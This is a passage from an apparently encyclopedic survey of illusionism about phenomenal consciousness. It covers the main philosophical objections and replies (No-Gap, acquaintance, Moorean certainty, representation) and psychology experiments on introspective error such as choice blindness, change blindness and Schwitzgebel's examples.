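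Shlegeris lists several things that the program's logic could not express. It could not state that no exchange of questions between two agents would reveal whether their colours match. It could not represent a default belief that is later given up, such as people's casual assumption, until someone describes the inverted spectrum, that others see red as they do. It also could not describe its own reasoning, so Shlegeris could not program the inference behind Armstrong's headless woman illusion. This is a serious limitation, because Shabasson and others also trace the illusion of phenomenal consciousness to inferences that people make without noticing.

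Muehlhauser hoped for a series of increasingly elaborate programs, until critics could hardly name a feature of human consciousness that the latest one lacked even in simplified form. He gave up because each mechanism needed a lot of code unrelated to consciousness, and he expected that an explanation of ten mechanisms would be too long for most people to read. He had also guessed that programming a proposed mechanism would clarify it perhaps a fifth of the time, but he lowered that estimate. He does not think the program is a compelling answer to critics who find illusionist theories too vague.

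He calls his selection of theories "illusionism-motivated", which makes him the most sympathetic to illusionism of these modelers. Chalmers lists him and Schwarz among writers who "may" be illusionists, though Schwarz says we do not have to call consciousness an illusion.

### What such a model could establish

A much better program, one that talked about its inner life as fluently as people do, would show that belief in phenomenal properties can arise without them only if the program had none. Chalmers argued in a 1987 article that almost any intelligent machine would say that it was conscious and find this puzzling, and that a convincing theory must therefore grant consciousness to machines. Illusionists cannot assume that he was wrong. Shlegeris's program avoids this problem because it is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious, but it is also so simple that it hardly has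 beliefs. The more convincingly a system believes in its own felt qualities, the easier it is for a realist to say that it has them.

Even an undisputed example of a system that would believe it has phenomenal states would show only how such a belief could arise, not how it arises in humans. The debunking argument needs the correct explanation of human beliefs about consciousness, but Schwarz only suspects that the nervous system uses the methods he describes. Chalmers suggests that researchers could test such proposals by comparing their predictions with people's intuitions, and by checking whether programs that use the proposed mechanisms produce reports like ours.

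A realist could also accept the result of those tests. In the tomato example, the calculation requires something to take the value R but does not specify what. If consciousness plays the causal role, as Chalmers suggests, then in people the variable would be the reddish feel. Schwarz could reply that the feel adds nothing to the explanation, because the calculation comes out the same whatever fills the role. That is a good reason to leave the feel out if the only evidence for it is what people believe and say, but it will not persuade anyone who, like Chalmers, believes in direct acquaintance.

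## Whether experience could merely seem phenomenal

Most people would easily understand how a computer program could report an inner life it did not have. Many philosophers think a person could not make the same mistake. In their view, if a woman's toe seems to her to hurt, it does hurt, and no discovery about her brain could show otherwise. If they are right, the distortion thesis is incoherent, and the arguments for illusionism must contain a mistake.

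### Two senses of "seem"

A drawing can look like a solid triangle without being one, but pain appears to allow no such difference between appearance and reality. The philosopher John Searle, whom Frankish quotes, wrote that "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality". According to Beghetto, Saul Kripke similarly held that anyone in the same epistemic situation as a person in pain is in pain. She calls the general claim the No-Gap thesis, and many realists think it refutes illusionism.

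Frankish replies that "seem" has two senses, which Beghetto calls "phenomenal" and "epistemic". Suppose it seems to a man that he is having an experience with a greenish feel. In the phenomenal sense, this means that he is having an introspective experience that feels just like a greenish one, so a greenish feel is present and does not merely seem to be. In the epistemic sense, it means that his brain represents him as having a greenish experience, which it can do even if he is not having one. People often use the epistemic sense, as when it seems to a woman reading a letter that her friend is angry, although she sees no angry face.

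The distinction matters because the objection amounts to a short argument:

1. It seems to me that I have a pain with a felt hurt.
2. If it seems so to me, then I have one.
3. So I have a pain with a felt hurt.

The argument looks convincing only if "seems" changes meaning between step 1 and step 2. If "seems" is used in the phenomenal sense throughout, step 2 is trivially true, but step 1 already includes the feel that illusionists deny. If it is used in the epistemic sense, everyone accepts step 1, but step 2 becomes the claim that a certain kind of judgement cannot be wrong, which needs support.

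Beghetto concludes that the two sides have reached an impasse. Both can accept that illusionism is possible only if there is a gap, so they have to settle whether it is possible in some other way. She thinks the impasse helps illusionists, who need illusionism only to be possible, whereas realists who rely on the No-Gap thesis hope to rule it out in advance. Even if illusionism is possible, though, it could still be very unlikely.

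Frankish also answers a version of the objection suggested by Martine Nida-Rümelin's remarks, though he does not claim that she would endorse it. A man who doubts that there is a green patch on the wall can still say that there seems to be one, but he cannot coherently retreat further and say only that there seems to seem to be one. Frankish agrees that we have no everyday way of correcting such a report when it is sincere and attentive. But he doubts that the man's authority comes from infallible knowledge, and borrows Dennett's suggestion that it may be more like a storyteller's authority over a story. Nobody can correct a novelist who says that her heroine has green eyes, even though those eyes do not exist. The comparison is imperfect because a novelist can change her story, while a woman with toothache cannot decide that her tooth feels fine. Illusionists would have to add that processes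 outside the woman's control produce the story.

People who raise the No-Gap objection can still keep much of it. Frankish grants that true and false introspective representations of a hurt are no different to the person who has them. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, adds that illusionists have no reason to deny that people with a headache feel some way because of it, in the ordinary sense of "feel". By contrast, nobody feels the natural loss of a hair. So illusionists can accept "if it seems to me that I am in pain, I am" as a claim about pain in the ordinary sense.

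Niikawa argues that the problem arises when philosophers add conditions to the ordinary notion. If a phenomenal feeling must by definition *be* different from everything physical and functional, people can reasonably doubt that any exist, because such feelings conflict with physicalism. If it must only *seem* different, even illusionists will agree that some exist. He finds no single definition on which realists and illusionists disagree about whether the doubt is reasonable, and he concludes that their dispute is fundamentally terminological. That may be true of their dispute over whether phenomenal consciousness exists. But a realist and an illusionist who agree that a headache feels some way can still disagree about whether this consists entirely of representations and reactions in the brain, which no definition will settle.

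### Direct acquaintance

Realists can support the No-Gap thesis with an account of how people know their own pains. Chalmers, for example, holds that anyone who has a phenomenal property is directly acquainted with it. Nida-Rümelin, in a passage that Frankish quotes, considers the view that having such a property and being aware of having it are the same thing. On that view, there is no step between having a pain and being aware of it where an error could occur.

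Frankish argues that this makes pain certain but "psychologically inert". On his view, a toothache can affect a woman's thoughts and words only if her mind represents it, and representations can be false. So even if her acquaintance with the toothache were infallible, what she thought or said about it could still be wrong.

Chalmers and Balog can answer the charge of inertness because they hold that the woman's most direct thought about her toothache contains the toothache. They therefore reject the premise behind the charge, that she can think about her pain only through a representation that could occur without it. They still have to explain how the pain affects the rest of the thought, which is easier for Balog, as a physicalist, than for Chalmers.

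Frankish doubts that a physical state could reveal itself directly to a physical creature. Jesse Prinz, a philosopher who identifies phenomenal properties with physical or functional ones, thinks it could. On his account, the neural states that make up an experience reveal themselves by being available to the systems for thought, without anything else representing them. Frankish replies that this would inform the person about what the state represents, not about the state itself. Someone who hears a weather forecast on the radio learns about the weather, not the radio's circuits. Prinz points out that experience also shows what the mind contributes, such as sharp boundaries between colours. Frankish thinks such contributions just misrepresent the world.

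Dennett's story of two coffee tasters raises a different problem. In Beghetto's telling, they are employed to keep a company's coffee tasting the same. One day they realize that they no longer like it, and they cannot tell whether the taste has slowly changed or their attitude to it has. If attitudes are part of how coffee tastes to someone, then acquaintance with the taste would have to include acquaintance with those attitudes, which Frankish thinks the theory does not allow. If attitudes affect only the tasters' judgements, then what an experience is like can again differ from what people think it is like. A realist can fairly reply that the tasters are comparing today's coffee with a memory, and that acquaintance covers only the present, but this leaves the tasters certain of very little.

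### Awareness without judgement

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, offer realists a way to accept such mistakes without giving up a secure kind of introspection. They borrow a distinction that Fred Dretske drew about perception. A cat can smell burning toast without having any concept of toast, but smelling *that the toast is burning* requires concepts. Similarly, a traveller who smells durian for the first time can attend to the experience before she can classify it, which Giustina and Kriegel call thing-introspection. If she then judges that her experience is of a certain kind, she is fact-introspecting, and her judgment implies that the experience resembles others she is not having now.

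Giustina and Kriegel argue that the familiar errors of introspection are errors of classification. A patient whose dentist is drilling into a numbed tooth may call the sensation a dull pain and later realize that it is only pressure, though the sensation need not have changed. In perception, someone who wrongly reports a butterfly may have misclassified another flying creature or may be hallucinating. Giustina and Kriegel think introspection fails only by misclassifying, and they challenge critics to produce a case in which the bare awareness of an experience, rather than its classification, was mistaken.

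Giustina and Kriegel also claim that this bare awareness may be infallible, but only if a particular theory of consciousness is correct, and they adopt the theory without arguing for it. On this theory, every conscious state represents itself, and an experience is reddish *because* it represents itself as reddish. Introspecting the experience means attending more to the part that represents the experience and less to the tomato. Introspection could not then be wrong about how the experience feels, because the feel would not be independent of this self-representation. They write that this infallibility is "no thanks to any special cognitive achievement".

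An illusionist could accept much of this theory, agreeing that a brain state represents itself as reddish and denying only that this makes it reddish. Frankish, discussing work by the philosopher Amber Ross, argues that a property that exists only because someone believes in it is not real, but is part of the content of a representation, as a character is part of a story. Self-representation is not quite belief, but it raises the same question of whether representing a property is enough to make it real.

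The distinction between things and facts also allows for the error that illusionists describe. A woman who is simply aware of her toothache has not judged that it has a phenomenal property. That judgement applies a concept, and Giustina and Kriegel accept that applying concepts can lead to error. So illusionists can say that she is aware of something real but misclassifies it as a felt quality. The error would then lie in her interpretation, not in what she is aware of through introspection. Realists will answer that bare awareness presents the feel itself, so nobody could misclassify it in that way, but illusionists have no reason to accept this.

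Beghetto examines a later version of the theory, in which Giustina argues that people must have some direct, concept-free awareness of their experiences. Without it, she thinks, nobody could acquire the concept of a new feel in the first place. Beghetto answers that illusionists do not think such concepts come from contact with real feels, and that an innate concept of experience like Kammerer's might be enough. She then presents a dilemma about the claim that this awareness is infallible:

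- **It never goes wrong but could have done.** The awareness and the experience must then be two different things, or they could not come apart. In that case the gap is conceivable and illusionism is coherent.
- **It could not possibly go wrong.** There is then no standard that it could fail to meet. Beghetto argues that it cannot meet one either, so it does not amount to knowledge.

The argument about impossible error is doubtful. Nobody can be wrong in thinking "I am thinking", because thinking it makes it true. Awareness of a felt hurt would be infallible in the same way only if it contained the hurt or brought it into existence. Illusionists deny that it does either, so the realist still needs a theory of consciousness to show that infallible awareness is possible.

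### Being surer of pain than of any argument

The Moorean reply does not rely on these theories. A realist can say that she is surer of her pain than of any premise in the case against it. If a valid argument leads to a conclusion she knows is false, she should reject one of its premises, even if she cannot tell which. Balog reasons this way about physicalism. She thinks the reasons for believing in qualia are stronger than the reasons for physicalism, and she would give up physicalism if she had to choose, though she thinks she does not have to.

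Chalmers's version starts from the premise that people sometimes feel pain. Illusionists may object that this assumes realism. Loginov reports that Daniel Stoljar, whose version starts from "I perceive a red object", replies that people know such things through introspection, not by inferring them from a philosophical theory. Similarly, Moore did not need a theory of the external world to know that he had hands.

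Loginov accepts this, and thinks that illusionists can too, provided that "pain" has its ordinary meaning. He disputes the step from pain to phenomenal properties. The step does not hold by definition, because Chalmers grants that illusionism is coherent, and nobody can coherently deny a definition. Loginov also doubts that the step is common sense. Anyone who leaves a kettle on the stove takes for granted that it is still there when nobody is looking, but he can find no everyday example that supports phenomenal properties as clearly. A patient asked what her pain feels like may say that something seems to be pricking her from the inside, and an illusionist can accept this as a comparison between two states. If she insists that something about the pain is left out of every such comparison, she may be right, but Loginov thinks that she is then no longer using ordinary language.

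He allows that research on how people use the word "pain" could help test this. But a realist could reply that people are often sure of things they find hard to put into words.

Kammerer answers that common sense cannot defeat a scientific theory, so a realist must claim a special certainty about pain, stronger than the evidence for any science. Illusionists can then explain that certainty as another effect of the illusion. The realist may reply that she is just as certain of her certainty, the illusionist may explain that too, and so on. As Loginov reports the argument, Kammerer expects the realist's claim to stop being obvious at some stage. She will then have to rely on a theory such as acquaintance, which already implies that illusionism is false.

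Chalmers replies that his evidence is the pain itself. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already think there is more to pain than illusionists allow. If realism is true, a realist may be entitled to her conclusion and still have no argument that should change an illusionist's mind.

A more modest realist might drop the appeal to certainty. Frankish notes philosopher Philip Goff's remark that data generally need not be certain. Frankish has no objection, because scientists are prepared to question uncertain data in light of theory. But a realist who accepts this gives up the Moorean shortcut and has to show that her theory explains more.

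### Whether the illusion needs an audience

If phenomenal consciousness is an illusion, it seems to need a viewer, as a conjuring trick does. If that viewer has to be conscious, illusionists have explained nothing. Frankish answers by extending Dennett's argument against the Cartesian theatre to introspection. He grants that something in the brain must produce introspective representations, but producing a representation is not the same as watching it. If vision does not need an inner viewer to appreciate its representation of a tomato, introspection does not need one either. In his view, being impressed by the illusion consists of many systems in the brain reacting to it, and the audience is the whole organism, or at least its central nervous system.

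Frankish thinks that even a theory with something like an inner display doesn't need a spectator. Humphrey's feedback loops would be new brain activity rather than a second showing of what the senses had already registered. The system monitoring these loops would only have to represent them. There might also be many small displays instead of one.

Some evidence against a single inner viewer comes from patients whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Each half then shows signs of its own consciousness. Frankish discusses an article by Nicole Marinsek and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who point out that, if illusionism is true, each half must be able to introspect and have the illusion. They tentatively conclude that both can, and suggest that even an intact brain may produce many separate illusions. Realists can describe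 the patients equally well by saying that each half has its own felt qualities, so the evidence does not help to choose between realism and illusionism.

Another form of the objection relies on an analogy with ordinary illusions. Someone who mistakes a post for a tree sees something that looks like a tree. Similarly, critics argue, introspection could create the illusion of a greenish feel only through a state that itself feels greenish. Illusionists would then have to explain that feel as another illusion, and so on without end.

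Frankish rejects the analogy. In his view, what an introspective state represents depends on its causes or its role in the mind, and a state can represent a greenish feel without having one. Pereboom instead treats the apparent feel of the introspective state as a further illusion, and he thinks the series of illusions comes to an end. Frankish finds this coherent but puzzling, since it is unclear why the representation of an experience should feel like the experience. He suspects that Kammerer has a simpler explanation, in which people's built-in theory lets them imagine an illusory pain only as a state that includes the pain.

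The series is endless only if every state that represents a feel must also have one, which illusionists deny. Prinz's objection does not depend on that premise. As Frankish summarizes it, if the states that make up the illusion are phenomenal, illusionists have not got rid of phenomenal properties. If they are beliefs, they are too coarse, because people can see many more shades of red than they have beliefs about. Frankish replies that the illusion may get its detail from sensory states, which are fine-grained without being phenomenal. Introspection might represent a shade's feel as "the phenomenal property with *this* kind of content". He admits that this is "hand-waving", but it is enough to show that Prinz's two options are not the only ones.

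### How a brain could represent what nothing has

Illusionists can resist the objections from No-Gap, acquaintance, Moore and the regress by rejecting a premise of each. The problem of representation is harder for them because it arises from views that many physicalists hold. Frankish accepts that illusionists need a theory to address it, and that a good one would solve much of the illusion problem.

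Many philosophers explain what a mental state is about in terms of its causes. On a simple theory of this kind, a state represents dogs because dogs typically cause it. If felt qualities do not exist, they have never caused anything, so on this theory no state could represent them. The introspective state would instead represent its usual cause, a quasi-phenomenal property, and would represent it correctly, so introspection would not be distorting anything.

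Frankish mentions two ways a mental state might represent a feel even if feels don't exist. The concept of a feel might combine concepts of real things, as the concept of a unicorn does. Or a state might represent a feel because feels would cause that state if they existed. Following Rey, he finds neither option attractive. The second would also require illusionists to say how a felt quality would affect a brain, although they think this has never happened.

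Realists such as Balog have a rival account, on which a thought about an experience contains the experience, much as a quotation contains the words it is about. Levine and Papineau have made similar proposals. Levine doubts that anyone could explain the richness of our thoughts about experience without appealing to real phenomenal properties. If these realists are right, only a creature with real reddish feels could have the concept of a reddish feel.

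But a thought doesn't represent something just by containing it. As Frankish remarks, putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron. A quotation refers to the words inside it because readers know what quotation marks are for. Rey argues that the brain would likewise need some mechanism to read off the features of the contained property and represent them to the rest of the system. That mechanism would do the representing, and illusionists could use it without supposing that the thought contains a feel. Levine and Papineau's theory is therefore unfinished too, though it is at least about a real property.

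Frankish prefers the idea that the content of a phenomenal concept depends on its functional role in the mind. The concept of phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, had meaning because of its place in chemists' theory, although phlogiston did not exist. Such a role could explain why people think of a feel as simple and private. It is less clear how the role could distinguish a reddish feel from a greenish one without relying on sensory states that already differ.

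His other option, the hybrid concept, openly relies on such states because it combines a general idea of a felt quality with an ability to recognize them. Frankish suggests that people may be born with the general idea, work it out for themselves, or learn it from others. It may also shape what they find when they introspect, just as someone might see a flat hologram as a solid object. This is a good answer to Levine's point about richness. People would need only one false idea, applied to a thousand real differences between sensory states, so the brain would not have to represent a thousand non-existent qualities to represent a thousand shades.

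Balog thinks that phenomenal concepts are too simple for anyone to build from other concepts. Frankish suspects that they only seem simple. He asks whether people with pain asymbolia, who recognize their pains but no longer find them unpleasant, have the same concept of pain as everyone else or one that lacks an emotional part. The condition suggests that pain has separable parts, but it does not show that the *concept* of pain does. Frankish also suspects that phenomenal concepts contain contradictory commitments and so do not describe any possible property. He denies that this makes them "mental junk", because they could still help people to express how stimuli affect them.

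Pete Mandik, a philosopher who also denies that there are phenomenal properties, doubts that the idea has any clear content. He argues that definitions of "phenomenal" only lead from one synonym to another. He adds that an illusion should affect people reliably, whereas few people outside philosophy departments find their experiences anomalous when they introspect. Frankish replies that people learn the concept through a kind of language game, in which they attend to how coffee smells, wonder where the colour of an after-image is, and imagine zombies. He thinks this preparation is common and that, after it and a little reflection, people reliably conclude that phenomenal properties are real. He compares this to the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle that misleads most people, but only if they already have some grasp of probability.

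The reply gives the concept some content, but it raises a difficulty for the distortion thesis. If people need to play a language game before they judge that their experiences are phenomenal, introspection may not be what strongly inclines them to make that judgement. Frankish can say that introspection gives people a caricature of their brain activity, and that the game gives them the concept with which they misread it. Psychologists could study how much each contributes by testing whether people who have never played the game are inclined to make the same judgement.

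## Experiments in which people misjudge their own experience

Even if the distortion thesis is coherent, it would be hard to believe if introspection were otherwise very accurate. Psychologists have documented mistakes in introspection for decades, but most are not about experience itself. People have been wrong about why they chose something, which thing they chose, how much of a scene they would notice and how long a task took them. Someone can be wrong about any of these and still be right about how things feel.

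### Why people chose as they did

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson also found this position effect with four different nightgowns and 378 people.

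Nisbett and Wilson guess that people held off choosing until the last item because they were in the habit of shopping around. If that habit made the last pair of stockings seem softest, a woman who said it felt softest was right about how it felt but wrong about the cause.

In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs, some of which hinted at answers to later questions. For example, the experimenters expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to say "Tide" when asked for a detergent. The hints doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Almost nobody gave the word pairs as a reason, although nearly all could remember them. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. About half of the students who gave an expected answer would presumably have given it without the hint, so some of these explanations may have been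 correct, but the experiment does not show which.

A third experiment used two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who had a European accent. He was warm in one and rigid and distrustful in the other. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version got cause and effect backwards, saying that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, though nothing suggests that they were wrong about being irritated.

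Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behaviour using everyday theories about what usually causes what, without observing the process that produced it, and that these explanations are right when the theory happens to fit. The best support for this comes from an experiment in which 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* where a drunk mother lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose version lacked it predicted much the same effect when the experimenters showed it to them later. Those who had read the description in the story therefore seem to have known no more about its effect than they could have guessed.

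Nisbett and Wilson discuss an experiment in which Philip Zimbardo and colleagues (1969) gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to do it again. Some people were given a good reason for repeating it and others a flimsy one. Those given the flimsy reason learned better and their skin reacted less to the shocks, supposedly because they had justified their decision by convincing themselves that the shocks were not so bad. But they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. Nisbett and Wilson take this as evidence that people can fail to report a change in their own responses. However, the shocks may have hurt just as much as before, in which case the ratings were right and only the body's reaction had changed. Skin responses and learning scores cannot settle this, because the two interpretations disagree about whether those measures track how much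 something hurts.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also accept that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, so they cannot rule out that people would do better if interrupted during a decision or trained to pay attention to it. Direct replications of the stocking study seem to be scarce, even though psychologists and philosophers often cite it.

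*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that the stocking study does not test introspection at all. It argues that people introspect the process of deciding but have to work out its causes by reasoning or from memory. This is a fair objection to anyone who cites the study as proof that introspection is untrustworthy in general, but it does less damage to Nisbett and Wilson's own claim, which is about people's ability to say what influenced them. Even that ability varies. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people were often highly accurate about how they had made a choice.

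### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The effect of position shows up only across many people's choices, so nobody can prove that any one shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, each photograph had a copy of the other face hidden behind it. The experimenter slid the rejected face across the table, covering the swap with his sleeve, and the participant picked it up and explained why she had chosen it.

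Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even when they had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27%. The total was at most 26% of all swaps, counting every sign of detection, including what people said in an interview afterwards.

People's explanations for faces they had rejected were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces they had chosen. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say that he liked her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

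People in this experiment were wrong about which face they had picked a few seconds earlier, and so about why they had picked it. They may still have been right about how the face in front of them looked, and the man who praised the dark hair may well have liked it.

It is also unclear how many of them were fooled. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people, each of whom saw eight swaps. In the first version, which used colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps at once. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Including the swaps they identified at this stage, participants had caught 92%. Ten of the 41 participants had never objected during the experiment, but they identified the swaps as well as the others did. Nine of the ten said they had thought the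 wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for them. Participants' pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised, widened after swaps they let pass as well as after swaps they objected to.

These results suggest that many people who explain a choice they never made know that they never made it. But people can more easily suspect a computer error or a wrong key press than a photograph changing on its way across a table. The second version, which used black-and-white faces like most earlier studies of choice blindness, also gives less support to this interpretation. Participants objected to 60% of the swaps at once and later identified only 29% of those they had let pass, which brought the total detected to 72%. Their pupils widened even after swaps they never reported, which might mean that they had noticed and forgotten, or that their brains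 had registered a mismatch they were not aware of.

If people fail to report swaps out of politeness, telling them to speak up should eliminate choice blindness. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes an online experiment that told people to report false feedback. They still accepted some choices that were not theirs, though how often depended on how different the options were and on how likely they thought a trick was. Gabriel Vogel, who describes a similar result in a doctoral thesis, thinks that an automatic system checks whether outcomes match intentions, and that reasoning can override it. Someone who trusts the experimenter will reason that the picture must be the one she chose. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found in three experiments that people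 were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed unreliable. This fits Vogel's idea, but it also fits the politeness explanation, since it is easier to complain to someone who seems incompetent.

People also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave people the face they wanted after a hand movement that should have produced the other one. Many rejected it with great confidence, and the rejection changed their later preferences. People seem to work out what they chose from several clues, including what their hand did, and these clues can lead them to accept a face they didn't want or reject one they did.

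### How much people think they see

Someone standing in a kitchen will probably say that she sees the whole room in detail and in colour. Experiments on change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene, cast doubt on this. Simons and Ambinder (2005) describe studies in which half of the observers did not notice that, during a brief interruption, a stranger had replaced the person they were talking to, or that two people in a photograph had swapped heads while the observer's eyes were moving.

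Most people expect to notice visual changes. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) summarizes a study by Daniel Levin and colleagues (2000) in which people predicted 83% success in detecting changes that only 11% of viewers had noticed. People were still overconfident when asked about two views more than an hour apart. In a later study, some people said the changes would "just pop out", and fewer than 15% mentioned memory as a factor.

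Beck and colleagues tested what people understand about the limits of their own vision. They showed students a picture of a room for two seconds, then a blank screen for a fifth of a second, then the same room with one object replaced, such as a clock by a wall hanging. Students who knew that something would change noticed the change more often than students who were looking for a pair of glasses and did not expect a change. The difference was greatest in cluttered rooms. Other students, who knew which object would change, predicted whether they would have noticed it. They expected to do equally well whether or not they knew to look for a change.

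These people wrongly predicted their ability to notice changes. To notice that a clock has vanished, a person must remember the clock and compare that memory with what is there now, and either step could fail in someone who saw both pictures vividly. Some philosophers and psychologists have nevertheless concluded that people are under a "grand illusion" about how much they see. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen argues in *The Grand Grand Illusion Illusion* that the main versions of this conclusion are untenable and that the experiments reveal only a modest and familiar illusion.

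The overconfidence persists partly because people seldom find out that they have missed a change. *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments* (2021) contrasts this with verbal memory, where someone who forgets a name knows that she has forgotten it. People can learn, though. In *The hazards of perception* (2019), people on a driver education course watched demonstrations of change blindness and then rated spotting important things on the road as harder than they had thought. People's confidence in particular answers is also much more accurate than their predictions of how well they will do, and *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* (2017) found it generally well calibrated.

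Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, had people look around realistic scenes in a virtual reality headset that tracked their eyes. The researchers then removed the colour from everything except the area around the point where each person was looking. Many people did not notice, although noticing required no memory of an earlier scene. In the most extreme condition, almost a third failed to notice when less than 5% of the display was in colour. In a second experiment, people who were deliberately attending to the edges of their view still missed the loss of colour over large areas.

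These participants took a mostly grey display to be colourful, so they misjudged the scene, but they may not have misjudged their experience. Perhaps the brain filled in the missing colours, so that the edges really did look colourful to them. Or perhaps the edges of vision never look very colourful, and people don't notice. In that case the participants were wrong about their experience, both in the headset and in everyday life.

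Odegaard, Chang and colleagues argue in *Inflation versus filling-in* (2018) that what people perceive at the edge of vision stays sparse, while people overrate how well they are perceiving it. They rely on experiments in which people can tell targets from blanks equally well at the centre and at the edge of vision, but are more likely to report a target at the edge when there is none. If they are right, people misjudge the quality of their own perception as it happens. That is close to an error about experience, though a realist could say that there is a real way the edge of vision looks and that people only rate it too highly.

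### A delay that people do not notice

People who have to respond to two things in quick succession, such as a tone and then a letter, are slow to respond to the second. The usual explanation is that a central stage of decision-making can handle only one task at a time, so the brain can't decide how to respond to the letter until it has finished with the tone. Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on introspection*, asked people to estimate after each trial how long they had taken to respond. Their estimates closely followed their real response times when they had a single task. When the two tasks overlapped, their estimates completely left out the delay to the second response.

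Marti, Sackur and colleagues (2010), in *Mapping introspection's blind spot*, asked people for eight estimates after every trial, covering when each of two signals arrived, when they decided and when they responded. The researchers used the answers to reconstruct an average trial as people remembered it. The remembered decision times matched the measured ones well, but people were largely unaware that their processing of the second signal had been delayed while they dealt with the first.

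People in this experiment misjudge the timing of their own processing. Marti and colleagues suggest that people become conscious of the second signal late. If so, a woman who says she responded promptly to the letter is wrong about how long she took but may be right about her experience, because she responded soon after she became conscious of the letter. Alternatively, she may have consciously seen the letter on time, waited, and forgotten the wait. Her estimates do not distinguish these explanations because she gives them after the trial.

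### Whether people know their present experience

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people mostly do not know what their experience is like even while they are having it, which the results above do not establish. He distinguishes not knowing why you chose a pair of socks from not knowing what it is like to see them, and he thinks people are bad at judging the second as well, even when they are calm, attentive and in no hurry. He still thinks that phenomenal consciousness is real and that any science of it will need introspection.

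Schwitzgebel starts with emotion. Someone who feels joy might ask herself whether it is in her head or her chest, whether it is more than a set of bodily sensations, and whether it has the same core every time. Comparable questions about a car, such as how many wheels it has, are trivial, but most people find the questions about joy difficult. Schwitzgebel does not think this is merely because they lack the words. In an example from home, his wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for the anger and does not find it. He thinks that she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he introspects.

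The anger example is the weaker of the two. As he recognizes, he might have been angry without feeling angry, and his wife could not have told the difference from his face. The questions about joy avoid this problem, but they are better evidence of ignorance than of error.

His second example is peripheral vision. Most people he asks say that a wide area in front of them, perhaps a square foot of their desk, looks sharp all at once. Yet the eye picks up fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Dennett suggested checking this with a playing card. You stare straight ahead, hold the card out to one side and slowly bring it towards the centre without moving your eyes. People are astonished at how close to the centre it has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen.

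The card experiment shows only that people overestimate what they can see. To test their judgments about experience itself, Schwitzgebel asks people to let their eyes wander over the cover of a book while they attend to how the rest of it looks. After some practice, most of them decide that only a tiny, rapidly moving area is ever clear, and that they were wrong before. Schwitzgebel argues that even if he talked them into a mistaken second opinion, introspection has still failed them, because they reached that opinion carefully and in good conditions. Either way, he says, they have made a mistake about a basic feature of their visual experience.

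Schwitzgebel thinks the original mistake comes from eye movements. When you wonder whether the stapler, the pen or the mouse pad looks clear, you look at it and it does, so you conclude that they are all clear at the same time. A defender of introspection can reply that each observation was accurate and the error lies in combining them, which Gorbachev and Frankish's classification would count as a faulty interpretation of good data. Schwitzgebel uses "introspection" for whatever method people normally use to reach judgements about their experience, and that includes combining the observations. The disagreement is partly about the word, but it affects what the example can prove.

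His third example is thought. In 2002 Chalmers and David Hoy ran a summer seminar for philosophers of mind in Santa Cruz, California, and spent a week on questions that included whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond any images, inner speech and emotions that go with it. At the end of the week, 17 participants said that it does and eight said that it does not. So either eight philosophers missed a feature of their own experience, or 17 believed in a kind of experience that does not exist.

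Schwitzgebel considers three ways in which conflicting reports about experience could all be correct. The first is that experience differs from person to person. He doubts this, because people's feet and livers vary only within limits, and he sees no reason why two people with similar brains and behaviour should have radically different streams of consciousness. The second is that introspection changes the experience it examines, so that thoughts acquire a feel in people who look for one. He replies that we would then still be ignorant about ordinary experience, which nobody is introspecting. The people who changed their minds about peripheral vision would also have been right both times, and wrong only in thinking that they had corrected a mistake. The third, that the philosophers in Santa Cruz meant different things by "feel", is harder to rule out. Schwitzgebel says that he is no longer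 tempted to think so when he tries the exercise himself, but this is weak support because he distrusts introspection.

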